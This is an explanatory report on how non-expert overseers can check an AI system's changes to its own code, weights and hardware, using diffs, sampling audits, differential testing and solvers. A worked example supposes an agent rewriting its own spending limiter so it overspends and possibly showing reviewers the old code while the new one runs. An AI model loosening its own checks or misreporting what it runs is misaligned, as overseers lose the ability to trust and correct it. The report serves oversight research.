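# Interpreting an AI's changes to its own code and hardware when its overseers are not experts

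## What overseers need to know when an AI changes itself

An AI system is one or more computer programs, and people change it as they change other software, by fixing faults, adding functions, making it faster or retraining it. Since 2025 AI systems have done a growing share of this work themselves, including work on their own tools and on the programs that train their successors. Each change still needs an overseer, a person or body that must approve, limit or reject it. Overseers include engineers on the team, company safety boards, outside auditors and regulators, and many of them cannot read a change in the form they receive it.

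In 2024, senior AI scientists meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites that statement and adds that approval without comprehension is meaningless. This is probably too strong, because an overseer who cannot read code can still establish some things about a change. Asking whether an overseer understands a change combines several questions, some much harder than others.

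### A spending limiter

Take an agent, meaning an AI system that acts over many steps without a person directing each one, which buys things for its owner. A small piece of ordinary code checks every purchase before it goes through:

```
refuse if spent + cost > limit
```

The agent rewrites its own code, and the check becomes:

```
refuse if spent > limit
```

Here `spent` is the total so far, `cost` is the price of the next purchase and `limit` is the cap the owner chose. With a limit of 100, 95 already spent and a purchase of 10, the old version computes 105 and blocks the purchase. The new version compares 95 with 100 and allows it, bringing the total to 105. The manual says only that the limiter "stops when the limit is reached".

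Both lines above are source code, the program text people can read. The computer runs a binary, the machine instructions made from that text. A diff is a listing of the lines that differ between two versions of a text, and a behavioural difference is an input on which the old and new versions of a system do different things. A specification is a statement, in prose or in mathematics, of what a system is supposed to do; the limiter's specification is that one sentence in the manual. With these terms the owner can ask four things:

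1. Is the running system the one I was shown?
2. What differs from the version before?
3. Does the difference affect behaviour?
4. Does the result match the specification?

Overseers first need to know whether the code they are shown is the code that is running. The machine runs a binary, and reading the source code can't prove that the binary was built from it. The agent might display the old line while the new one runs. It is also possible that nobody restarted the program after the edit, so the old version is still running. A repeatable build, a process by which anyone who starts from the same source code gets an equivalent binary, lets a second party check the link between the two without understanding the program.

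Finding what differs is also mechanical, at least for something this small. A diff shows that `+ cost` was removed, and a person who has never programmed can see that the rule no longer includes the price of the next purchase. Diffs are less useful when a system changes in many small steps. Bodkin and colleagues cite Casserini and colleagues (2026), who use the term "agentic entropy" for a drift of the whole system that comparing code line by line fails to capture.

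Whether the difference affects behaviour takes some reasoning. As long as no cost is negative (a refund, say), the new version refuses only purchases that the old version would have refused too. So every behavioural difference is a purchase that the old code blocked and the new code allows, and these are exactly the cases where

limit − cost < spent ≤ limit.

With a limit of 100 and a cost of 10, the two programs differ only when the total is above 90 and no more than 100. A tester who tries a few purchases at a total of 40 will see no difference. The new rule also doesn't limit the size of the overspend. At a total of 95, it allows a purchase of 5,000 and refuses only the next one. If the edit were instead `refuse if cost > limit - spent`, the diff would flag that line too, but for amounts in whole cents the program would behave as it did before. The size of a textual change is therefore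 a poor guide to the size of its effect. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging flag.

The only guide left is the manual, and its phrase "stops when the limit is reached" can be read two ways. An owner who takes the limit as a ceiling on the total will say that it rules out a total of 105. Someone defending the new code could answer that the limit had not been reached at 95, so the next purchase was allowed. (At a total of exactly 100, the new code fails on either reading, because 100 > 100 is false and one more purchase gets through.) Programming skill cannot settle the case at 95. Somebody with the authority to do so has to decide what the sentence means. Even a formal proof, a machine-checked demonstration that a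 program meets a mathematical specification on every permitted input, has to wait for that decision, because the specification depends on it.

A good answer to one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, the new limiter overspends even if its build is perfectly repeatable.

### Where a change can sit

The limiter is part of the scaffold, the ordinary program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. To review a change to the scaffold, someone has to read source code and the instructions to the model, which are usually in English. A lay overseer can read only the instructions directly, and reading them isn't enough to predict how the model will act on them. Researchers have already built agents that rewrite their own scaffolds.

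Training code is the program that produces the model. To judge a change to it, a reviewer would have to read the code, its settings and a description of the training data, then predict what sort of model will result weeks later. AI is already good at altering such code. With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much slack the starting code had and should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The correctness checks matter more to an overseer than the size of the speed-up, because an overseer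 who does not read the rewritten program has only those checks to tell a faster method from one that skips a step.

The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a neural network does. A large model has billions of them, with no readable source code behind them. A diff of two sets of weights is easy to compute and completely accurate, but it is only a very long list of small increases and decreases. Bodkin and colleagues explain why this helps so little by quoting Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), who point out that designers did not write the system's behaviour into the program and that nobody can yet read it off the weights. Seeing what differed in the limiter went most of the way to showing what the change did, but a complete list of changed weights is almost no help in judging whether a change matters.

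Short, low-level routines called kernels carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. Fortune (2025) described an "AI CUDA engineer" from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, in which several AI agents together optimise the kernels that run on Nvidia's processors. A reviewer of a kernel has to understand how thousands of simultaneous operations share memory and how computers round numbers. Computers store most fractions inexactly, so the order of an addition can change the result. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001 depending on which pair the program adds first. A faster kernel often adds in a different order, so demanding identical output would reject many harmless rewrites. Somebody therefore has to choose how much deviation to accept, and an overseer who is not an expert lacks the knowledge to choose well.

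The last place is the chip. Engineers describe a circuit in something like a programming language. Software turns that description into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and their connections, and then into a layout, the geometry a factory uses to make the chip. A trained reviewer can read the description, but nobody reads the netlist or layout of a modern processor from end to end. Once the chip is made, checking whether it matches the design the overseer approved requires a laboratory.

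An overseer who watches only one of these places can miss a change in another. Suppose the limiter gets the cost of each purchase from the model. If a retrained model outputs zero for every cost, the limiter no longer limits spending, even though its code is correct and a diff of the scaffold shows no changes.

### How much of this work AI already does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, but they need careful interpretation. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before it launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and because other automatic tools, rather than people, wrote some of the remaining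 lines.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, according to the amended filing for Anthropic's stock-market flotation, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. This newer figure may not measure the same thing as the earlier 80%. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company never defines a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of edits, and does not disclose how much of the code goes into production without human edits. The figure also rests on internal records that no third party has verified. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of the same percentage.

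The figures for code volume have a similar problem. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing's figure, as reported by Business Standard, was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the company counted differently, and it is unclear from the published descriptions which happened. There is little doubt that output rose. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

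Who writes the code is weak evidence of who decides what it should do. In September 2026 Anthropic published ratings that come closer to measuring who decides. They place its research and development work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop), devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" (AL4) 26% of the work as of August, up from under 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at "collaborates" (AL3) or higher. None had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, such as messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

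Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's definition of "leads", in which Claude completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They observe that a person can do all three without understanding the result. The owner of the spending agent, for example, could do them and still end up with the new limiter.

Anthropic invited METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, to examine internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company develops its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with roughly 80% of the speed-up coming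 from the use of AI in research and development. METR also found that researchers use the models mainly as assistants and that progress does not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its findings, and METR warned that readers have to trust its judgement more than usual.

According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says in the amended filing that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models by itself, without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

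### Three ways of lacking expertise

"Not an expert" can describe three quite different people, and what helps one of them may do nothing for the next.

Some overseers have no training. The agent's owner may never have written code, which no longer prevents anyone from commissioning software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people from every major occupation succeed at coding tasks, meaning that they get done what they set out to do. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The limiter's error was in how the work was done. An untrained overseer can still ask a trained one for help, and the owner may well be the better judge of what "limit" means.

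Other overseers could understand any given change but don't have time to read them all. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error in Anthropic's systems. According to Anthropic, the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a human four years. If each fix were as simple as the limiter and took ten minutes to check, reviewing this one engineer's project would take 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of changes to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything experts can't understand, and on these numbers they seem right. They propose checking a sample through comprehension audits, in which an independent examiner picks a change and questions the people responsible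 for it, without AI assistance, to find out whether they understand it. Companies are also giving AI part of the reviewing. With the service described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), Claude can review, fix and approve changes where a team's policy allows. The company warns that it may miss bugs, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

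Sometimes no expert understands the design yet. More training and more hours do not help then, because there is no one to learn from. Nuclear operators and drug manufacturers also have to show that they know their systems, but as Bodkin and colleagues note, those systems rest on principles that scientists understand well. To allow for this difference, their own scheme requires a team to explain the architecture of its work in depth, but does not require it to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry can explain.

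Experimenters can test all three kinds of overseer with a seeded change, which they plant themselves so that they know what a correct audit should find. This works even for weights, because an experimenter can train a habit into a model and know it is there without knowing which weights encode it.

The same person can fit each description in one morning. An engineer who understands the limiter's diff at a glance may not have time to read the four hundred other diffs in the queue, and can interpret new weights barely better than the agent's owner can. The engineer still has to decide about the new weights, even though how they work will remain partly unknown however long anyone studies them.

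## What theory says about judging a change one only partly understands

One line of algebra was enough to list every purchase on which the old and new spending limiters differ, but no method can do this for every pair of programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never exceeding a spending limit. No procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. Properties of a program's text are easier to check, and a simple search can settle whether it contains the word `limit`.

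Whether two programs behave alike is also undecidable. Suppose a tool could always determine this. Someone could then take any program Q and write a limiter that first runs Q, ignores the result and makes the usual check. This limiter behaves like the original if Q finishes, but never reaches the check if Q runs for ever. Comparing the two limiters with the tool would therefore show whether Q finishes, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for every Q. So no tool can always determine for an overseer whether a difference between two versions affects behaviour.

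Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that handles every program and always answers, but it allows one that handles many programs and answers "can't tell" for the rest. It also doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program, such as the limiter. Overseers don't have to accept arbitrary programs, either. A company or regulator can require builders to write in a restricted style, for example with a fixed limit on how many times each loop can repeat, and can refuse any change that the checking tool fails to settle. Builders will then have to rewrite some harmless changes, but that is probably a small burden when the builder is an AI.

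In practice, the number of possible inputs is often a bigger obstacle than undecidability. If the limiter stores its three amounts as 32-bit numbers, there are 2^96 possible inputs, or about 8 × 10^28. A machine that tried a billion per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to compare the two versions on all of them. A neural network turns one input into one output in a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes, and in principle an overseer could compare the old and new weights on every possible input. But there are far too many inputs to try, and nobody has a short algebraic proof that would replace the search.

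### When checking is easier than making

A check also has to be practical for the people available to do it. AI researchers call this general problem scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues report that Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as using limited human oversight effectively when training AI, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The first definition fits an engineer with four hundred diffs to review, and the second fits an overseer facing a design that no expert understands. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using the proposed methods in production.

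Many of these methods rely on checking being easier than making, and sometimes it is far easier. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed answer takes a split second. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, where recognising something differs from recalling it, and to the P versus NP problem in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of them are slow to solve. But problems are in NP because their solutions are quick to check, so factoring is weak evidence about whether reviewing code is easier than writing it.

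In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large codebase but can much more easily confirm a bug that an AI points out. With the limiter, for example, anyone told that the limit is 100, that 95 has been spent and that the next purchase is 10 can confirm the overspend in seconds. Confirming that no purchase can cause an overspend is much harder, because one example isn't enough and the reviewer needs either a proof or a great many tests. Approving a change requires this harder kind of claim, that a bug is absent.

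Wei is more optimistic in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though people can quickly check that it works. A visitor can see whether the photos load, but can't tell by looking whether the site leaks passwords.

Sceptics add that an author can stick to techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever arrives, and that stating exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it. Defenders of the asymmetry reply that it only has to hold in relative terms. Someone who asks for a program that finishes, and receives one that finishes only if an unsolved conjecture is true, can reject it and ask for another. This reply seems right when the overseer can refuse freely and notices when something is unclear. It helps less with a change like the new limiter, which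 looks clear.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Studies that find verification easier usually give the verifier a standard to check against, but writing that standard carries the same risk of leaving something out as producing the work does. The paper also cites a contrary result, in which language models were better at writing test oracles (the parts of a test that define the right answer) than at telling which ones were correct. *The Verification Horizon* goes further and argues that verifying coding agents' work has become harder than producing it. Any test or reviewer is only a stand-in for what people intended, and training a system to satisfy the stand-in widens the gap between the two.

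The difficulty of checking a change varies, however. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that an AI verifier's success depends on the difficulty of the problem, the ability of the system that produced the answer, and the verifier's own ability. Builders can also make their work easier to check. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models to convince a weaker verifier, and people found the resulting reasoning easier to follow. A formal proof is the extreme case, because a small, simple program can check it and flattery has no effect on the result.

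### How little a clean review proves

Suppose that 2% of the changes an AI proposes are harmful and that reviewers never raise a false alarm. Of 10,000 changes, 200 are harmful. A reviewer who catches 30% of harmful changes stops 60 and passes the other 140, together with the 9,800 harmless ones. Among the 9,940 changes with a clean review, 140 are harmful, which is 1.41%. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

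P(harmful, given a clean review) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability before the review and s is the share of harmful changes that the reviewer catches.

| Review that found nothing | Harmful changes missed, out of 200 | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2.00% |
| One reviewer who catches 30% | 140 | 1.41% |
| Two such reviewers who miss the same things | 140 | 1.41% |
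| Two such reviewers who err independently | 98 | 0.99% |
| One reviewer who catches 95% | 10 | 0.10% |

A clean review from a weak reviewer is only slightly better than no review. If reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of catching a flaw, it takes nine of them to do better than one reviewer with a 95% chance. Eight would still miss the flaw about 5.8% of the time (0.7^8), compared with 5% for the stronger reviewer.

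Assuming no false alarms makes a clean review seem more informative than it may be. A reviewer who flags 30% of all changes at random also catches 30% of the harmful ones, but a clean review from them leaves the probability of harm at exactly 2%. Overseers also usually don't know s. They can estimate it by planting faults in some changes, but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted faults resemble real ones.

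### Checking a sample

If there are too many changes to review, the overseer can pick some at random and examine them properly. Let f be the share of changes that would fail a proper examination. One randomly chosen change passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. To have at least a chance d of finding a failure, the overseer needs

(1 − f)^n ≤ 1 − d.

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − f) is negative, gives

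n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

With a failure rate of f = 5% and a detection probability of d = 90%, the required number of samples is 2.303 / 0.0513 = 44.9, so 45 are enough. Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation to plan their comprehension audits. If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail, 17 audits find at least one failure with 99% probability. If only 1% would fail, a 90% chance of finding one requires 230 audits.

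The formula doesn't depend on the total number of changes, so 45 samples are enough for 2,000 changes or two million. This makes sampling attractive when an AI produces the changes. But the formula assumes that the examiner recognises every failure. If the examiner recognises only 30% of them, the effective f falls from 5% to 1.5%, and the overseer needs 153 samples instead of 45. The overseer also has to choose the samples at random, because examining 45 changes from one careful team would reveal very little about the others.

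Sampling is a poor way to find a single bad change. If an AI has altered one module among 1,000, inspecting 45 at random gives a 4.5% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance requires inspecting 900. (The formula gives 2,302, more than there are, because it assumes so many modules that inspecting some doesn't noticeably reduce the number left.) Bodkin and colleagues designed their audits to detect a systematic loss of understanding, which would show up in many contributions. An overseer looking for one deliberate alteration needs a method that covers every module, such as a mechanical comparison with the previous version.

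### Whether AI reviewers share the authors' mistakes

The difference between 1.41% and 0.99% depends entirely on whether the second reviewer misses the same things as the first. If an AI wrote the change, the AI reviewing it may also have the blind spot that produced the fault.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is misleading. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel and colleagues therefore use

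similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for independent models. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after they controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and they note that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

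More recent models share at least as much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They went wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express the loss, Hossain and colleagues use

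effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between errors. Three judges at 0.56 provide the evidence of about 1.4. Hossain and colleagues also prompted five smaller models in two different ways each, which made ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provide the evidence of about 3.5.

The 0.56 comes from judging responses, not reviewing code, so it serves here only as an illustration. If two reviewers each catch 30% of harmful changes and their misses correlate at 0.56, both miss a harmful change 61% of the time (0.49 + 0.56 × 0.21). The remaining probability of harm is then 1.22%, and the second reviewer provides less than half the benefit of an independent one.

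Reviewers can miss the same harmful changes even if their training differs. Suppose half of all harmful changes are easy to catch and each reviewer catches 60% of those, but nobody catches any of the other half. Each reviewer then catches 30% overall. Two reviewers working independently would both miss 58% of harmful changes, compared with 49% if every change were equally hard to catch, because most of the changes the first reviewer misses are ones the second can't catch either.

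AI-written programs do fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-defence program. Ron and colleagues collected 48 AI-written versions and ran them on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which is also how the limiter went wrong. Redundancy still helped, as having three versions vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

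*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

There is less evidence on reviewers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by one Claude model, including code and tutorials. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. The study has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. Because the errors were planted, it also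 can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 55 patches that contained real mistakes by AI agents but had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Even at the best setting, the reviewers accepted 45% of them. For 32 of the 55, it is debatable whether the original request required what the patch got wrong. Two of the three authors also work for a company that makes a review tool. Because the patches came from many different agents, the study doesn't test whether a reviewer misses the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes the experiment needed to test this, which would seed realistic changes with known defects and compare reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model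 and an independent one.

Giving reviewers different evidence may matter more than using different models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which several models voted on risky proposals. The models approved 62.9% of the proposals when they all read the same evidence and 22.9% when their sources were independent.

Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that without a specification, even a reviewer very different from the code's writer can only compare code with code. In a small test, he planted one bug in each of five functions, each breaking an industry rule, and ran four AI reviewers five times on each function. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude declared the swapped figures correct in all five runs, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. All four reviewers missed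 a violation of the medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the principal diagnosis. Tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, although Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. A hospital billing clerk who knows the diagnosis rule could have asked for a test of it without being able to read the code.

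## Comparing the new version with the old one and with its documentation

If nobody has written down what a program should do, an overseer can use the previous version in place of a specification, since it at least shows what the program did before the change. The overseer can compare the text of the two versions or their behavior. Comparing text takes much less work but reveals less.

A diff program finds the longest sequence of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, and lists every other line as removed or added. It ignores what the lines do. Renaming the variable `spent` throughout a large program could fill a diff with hundreds of lines without affecting any purchase, while adding a zero to the limit raises it tenfold and changes only one line. Some tools ignore comments and spacing by first parsing both versions into trees of operations, but they still show the renamed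 variable. The program's behaviour can also change when the diff is empty, for example because someone has updated a library it relies on.

### Running both versions on the same inputs

In differential testing, a tester runs both versions on the same inputs and keeps those on which the versions disagree. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) counts a disagreement if only one version crashes, if both crash with different types of error, or if neither crashes and their outputs differ. It removes timestamps and similar details from the output. It also reruns every test and discards any whose result changes, because some programs give different results from run to run for reasons unrelated to the edit.

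The spending limiter has few enough cases to count them all. With a limit of 100, costs from 1 to 10 and totals from 0 to 199, there are 2,000 possible inputs. For a cost of c, the old and new versions disagree when the total is between 101 − c and 100, which is c different totals. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 disagreements, or 2.75% of the inputs. The chance that 50 random tests miss all of them is 0.9725^50, or about 25%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a tester needs 108 tests. If the tester draws totals from 0 to 999,999 instead, 50 tests miss every disagreement 99.97% of the time.

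Choosing the tests well is better than running more of them. When the total is exactly 100, the two versions give different results for every cost, so one test at that boundary reveals the problem. Simulating a whole shopping trip also reveals it every time, because if the agent keeps buying until the limiter refuses, the total always ends at or below 100 with the old version and above 100 with the new one.

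Hu and colleagues found something similar in real software. They studied 439 pull requests (proposed changes that developers discuss before accepting them) to four Python libraries, using tests written by a language model. An earlier tool, Testora, exposed a behavioural difference in 251 of them, and giving it five times as many tests raised this only to 277. DiffTestGen exposed differences in 350, with less than a quarter as many tests as the larger Testora run. It works out how a test can reach the changed code, then gives the model a list of the changed lines its tests have not yet run. On average, it cost 4 cents and took 16 minutes per change. None of the three set-ups found a difference in another 69 pull requests. Most of these were tidying or compatibility work, so there may have been little to find, but the result would be the same if the tools had missed something.

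### Asking a solver for a disagreement

Symbolic comparison treats the inputs as unknowns, so nobody has to pick values. It builds on symbolic execution, which *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) describes as running a program on symbols that each represent a whole set of inputs. For the limiter, the question becomes:

find whole numbers with 0 ≤ spent ≤ 199 and 1 ≤ cost ≤ 10
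such that (spent + cost > 100) and (spent > 100) have different answers.

A solver is a program that searches for values that meet logical conditions. It can search for an input on which the old and new versions give different results. If it finds one, it returns it, such as a total of 95 and a cost of 10. If it reports that no such input exists, it has proved that the versions agree on every permitted input. It may also stop without an answer or run out of time, especially on large programs with many loops.

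The solver checks a formula translated from the program, so its answer is only as reliable as the translation. For example, the edit `refuse if cost > limit - spent` is harmless in ordinary arithmetic. But many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, and in some languages adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 then gives −2,147,483,648. At a total of 2,147,483,647 and a cost of 1, the original therefore computes a negative sum and allows the purchase, while the edited version refuses it. The range of 0 to 199 excludes this case. Without such a range, the solver finds the disagreement only if the formula describes the machine's arithmetic correctly.

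Language models have begun to do some of this translation. *A Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Engine for Compilation-Free Patch Presence Testing* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a program contains a particular security fix. A model helps turn two pieces of code into logic, and a solver called Z3 decides whether they are equivalent. The model repairs any formula that Z3 rejects as malformed, but never decides equivalence itself. *Lares* (2025) also uses Z3, but relies on a model's judgement when the solver fails. The first tool's stricter design seems better for an overseer, although if the model mistranslates the code, Z3 can correctly evaluate a formula that doesn't represent it.

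### Who decides which output is right

When the two versions produce different outputs, the difference doesn't show which version is right. Testers call whatever decides whether an output is correct an oracle, and finding one is the test-oracle problem. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) points out that when two programs that should meet the same specification disagree, at least one has a bug. This doesn't apply to an old and a new version, because developers usually change a program to change what it does. Even programs with the same specification can disagree harmlessly, because a specification can allow more than one behaviour. For this reason, *CornerCase* (2026), which compares implementations of network protocols, has a language model score each disagreement from 0 to 10. Comparing versions also misses any faults they share, since these produce no disagreement.

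The limiter's owner can judge whether its behavior is correct when shown a case such as a purchase of 10 with 95 of 100 already spent. A team with hundreds of changes needs something faster. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) introduced Testora, a tool that judges differences in behavior against the developer's own description of the change. One pull request to the scientific library SciPy was described only as adding support for more kinds of input array. However, for the same 14 numbers, a function that estimates entropy returned 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 after it. Nothing in the description explained the difference, so Testora reported it as unintended. Of the differences Testora reported as unintended, 58% were in fact unintended, and it caught 60% of the unintended differences.

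Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, describe a tool called ORION. For each changed function, a model lists what should change and what should stay the same, then writes tests for both. In one example, developers changed a video downloader to handle broken Vimeo links. Tests based only on that aim would cover only broken links. ORION also tested working links, and that test failed because the change had made the downloader treat valid links as broken.

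Fu and colleagues tested several tools on 77 pull requests that introduced a regression (something that used to work and no longer does) and 77 with no known regression. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall. The figures in the last two columns come from Bayes' theorem, assuming that 2% of all changes introduce a regression.

| Tool | Regressions caught, out of 77 | False alarms, out of 77 | Probability of a regression after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
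|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 14 | 10 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 5) | 32 | 13 | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| ORION (DeepSeek) | 49 | 34 | 2.9% | 1.3% |

Given these numbers, an alarm alone from any of the tools is weak evidence. ORION's alarms are more useful than the table suggests because they come with a test that a person can rerun, which passes on the old version and fails on the new one. Fu and colleagues ran ORION on 1,459 recently accepted changes and ended up with nine reproducible bug candidates, eight of which the projects' maintainers confirmed. They recommend using ORION to advise developers, not to block changes automatically.

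### Recovering a specification from the system

Sometimes the overseer has no usable specification and has to recover one from the system. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues first described in 1999, records a program's values as it runs and reports likely invariants, which are conditions that held on every recorded run. For the old limiter, it could report that `spent` never exceeds `limit` after a purchase goes through. If the new version overspent on even one run, this condition would disappear from the list, and an overseer who can't read code could notice that it was missing. But if every run stopped at a total of 40, Daikon would produce the same list for both versions. It might also report that no purchase costs more than 10 because that was true in every test, even though the limiter doesn't enforce it.

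In requirement-to-code tracing, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, as aviation software standards require. They can then look for requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody asked for. In the limiter, the requirement "stops when the limit is reached" would still be linked to the check after the edit, because the check is still there. A complete set of links shows that someone addressed every requirement, but not necessarily correctly.

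Language models can compare documentation with code directly, but they tend to flag nearly every function as inconsistent. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *DocPrism*, asked models to find inconsistencies in 1,991 functions from 20 real projects. GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% of the functions and Llama 3.1 flagged 90% to 97%, largely because documentation leaves out details in the code. DocPrism has the model sort the inconsistencies by type and then discards those that are only omissions. This cut the share of functions flagged to 14–19%, and 63% of the flags were correct. Checking by hand, Xu and colleagues found real errors in 11% of the functions, which they consider a conservative lower bound.

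Even when a tool correctly flags a mismatch between code and documentation, someone still has to work out which of the two is wrong. In one project, the code returned the highest position in a list, but according to the documentation it should have returned that position plus one. Xu and colleagues argue that nobody can tell which to fix without knowing the project well. They also tested an earlier tool on real Java code, where 8% of its flags were correct, compared with 83% on artificially paired code and documentation.

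Tests can make such comparisons stricter. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) has a model write tests from the documentation alone and runs them on the existing code. If a test fails, the model writes a fresh version of the function from the same documentation. CASCADE reports a mismatch only if the fresh version passes a test that the existing code fails, and fails none that the existing code passes. One text-handling function was documented as ignoring capitalization but didn't. A test that checks whether "HELLO World!" starts with "hell" exposes the mismatch.

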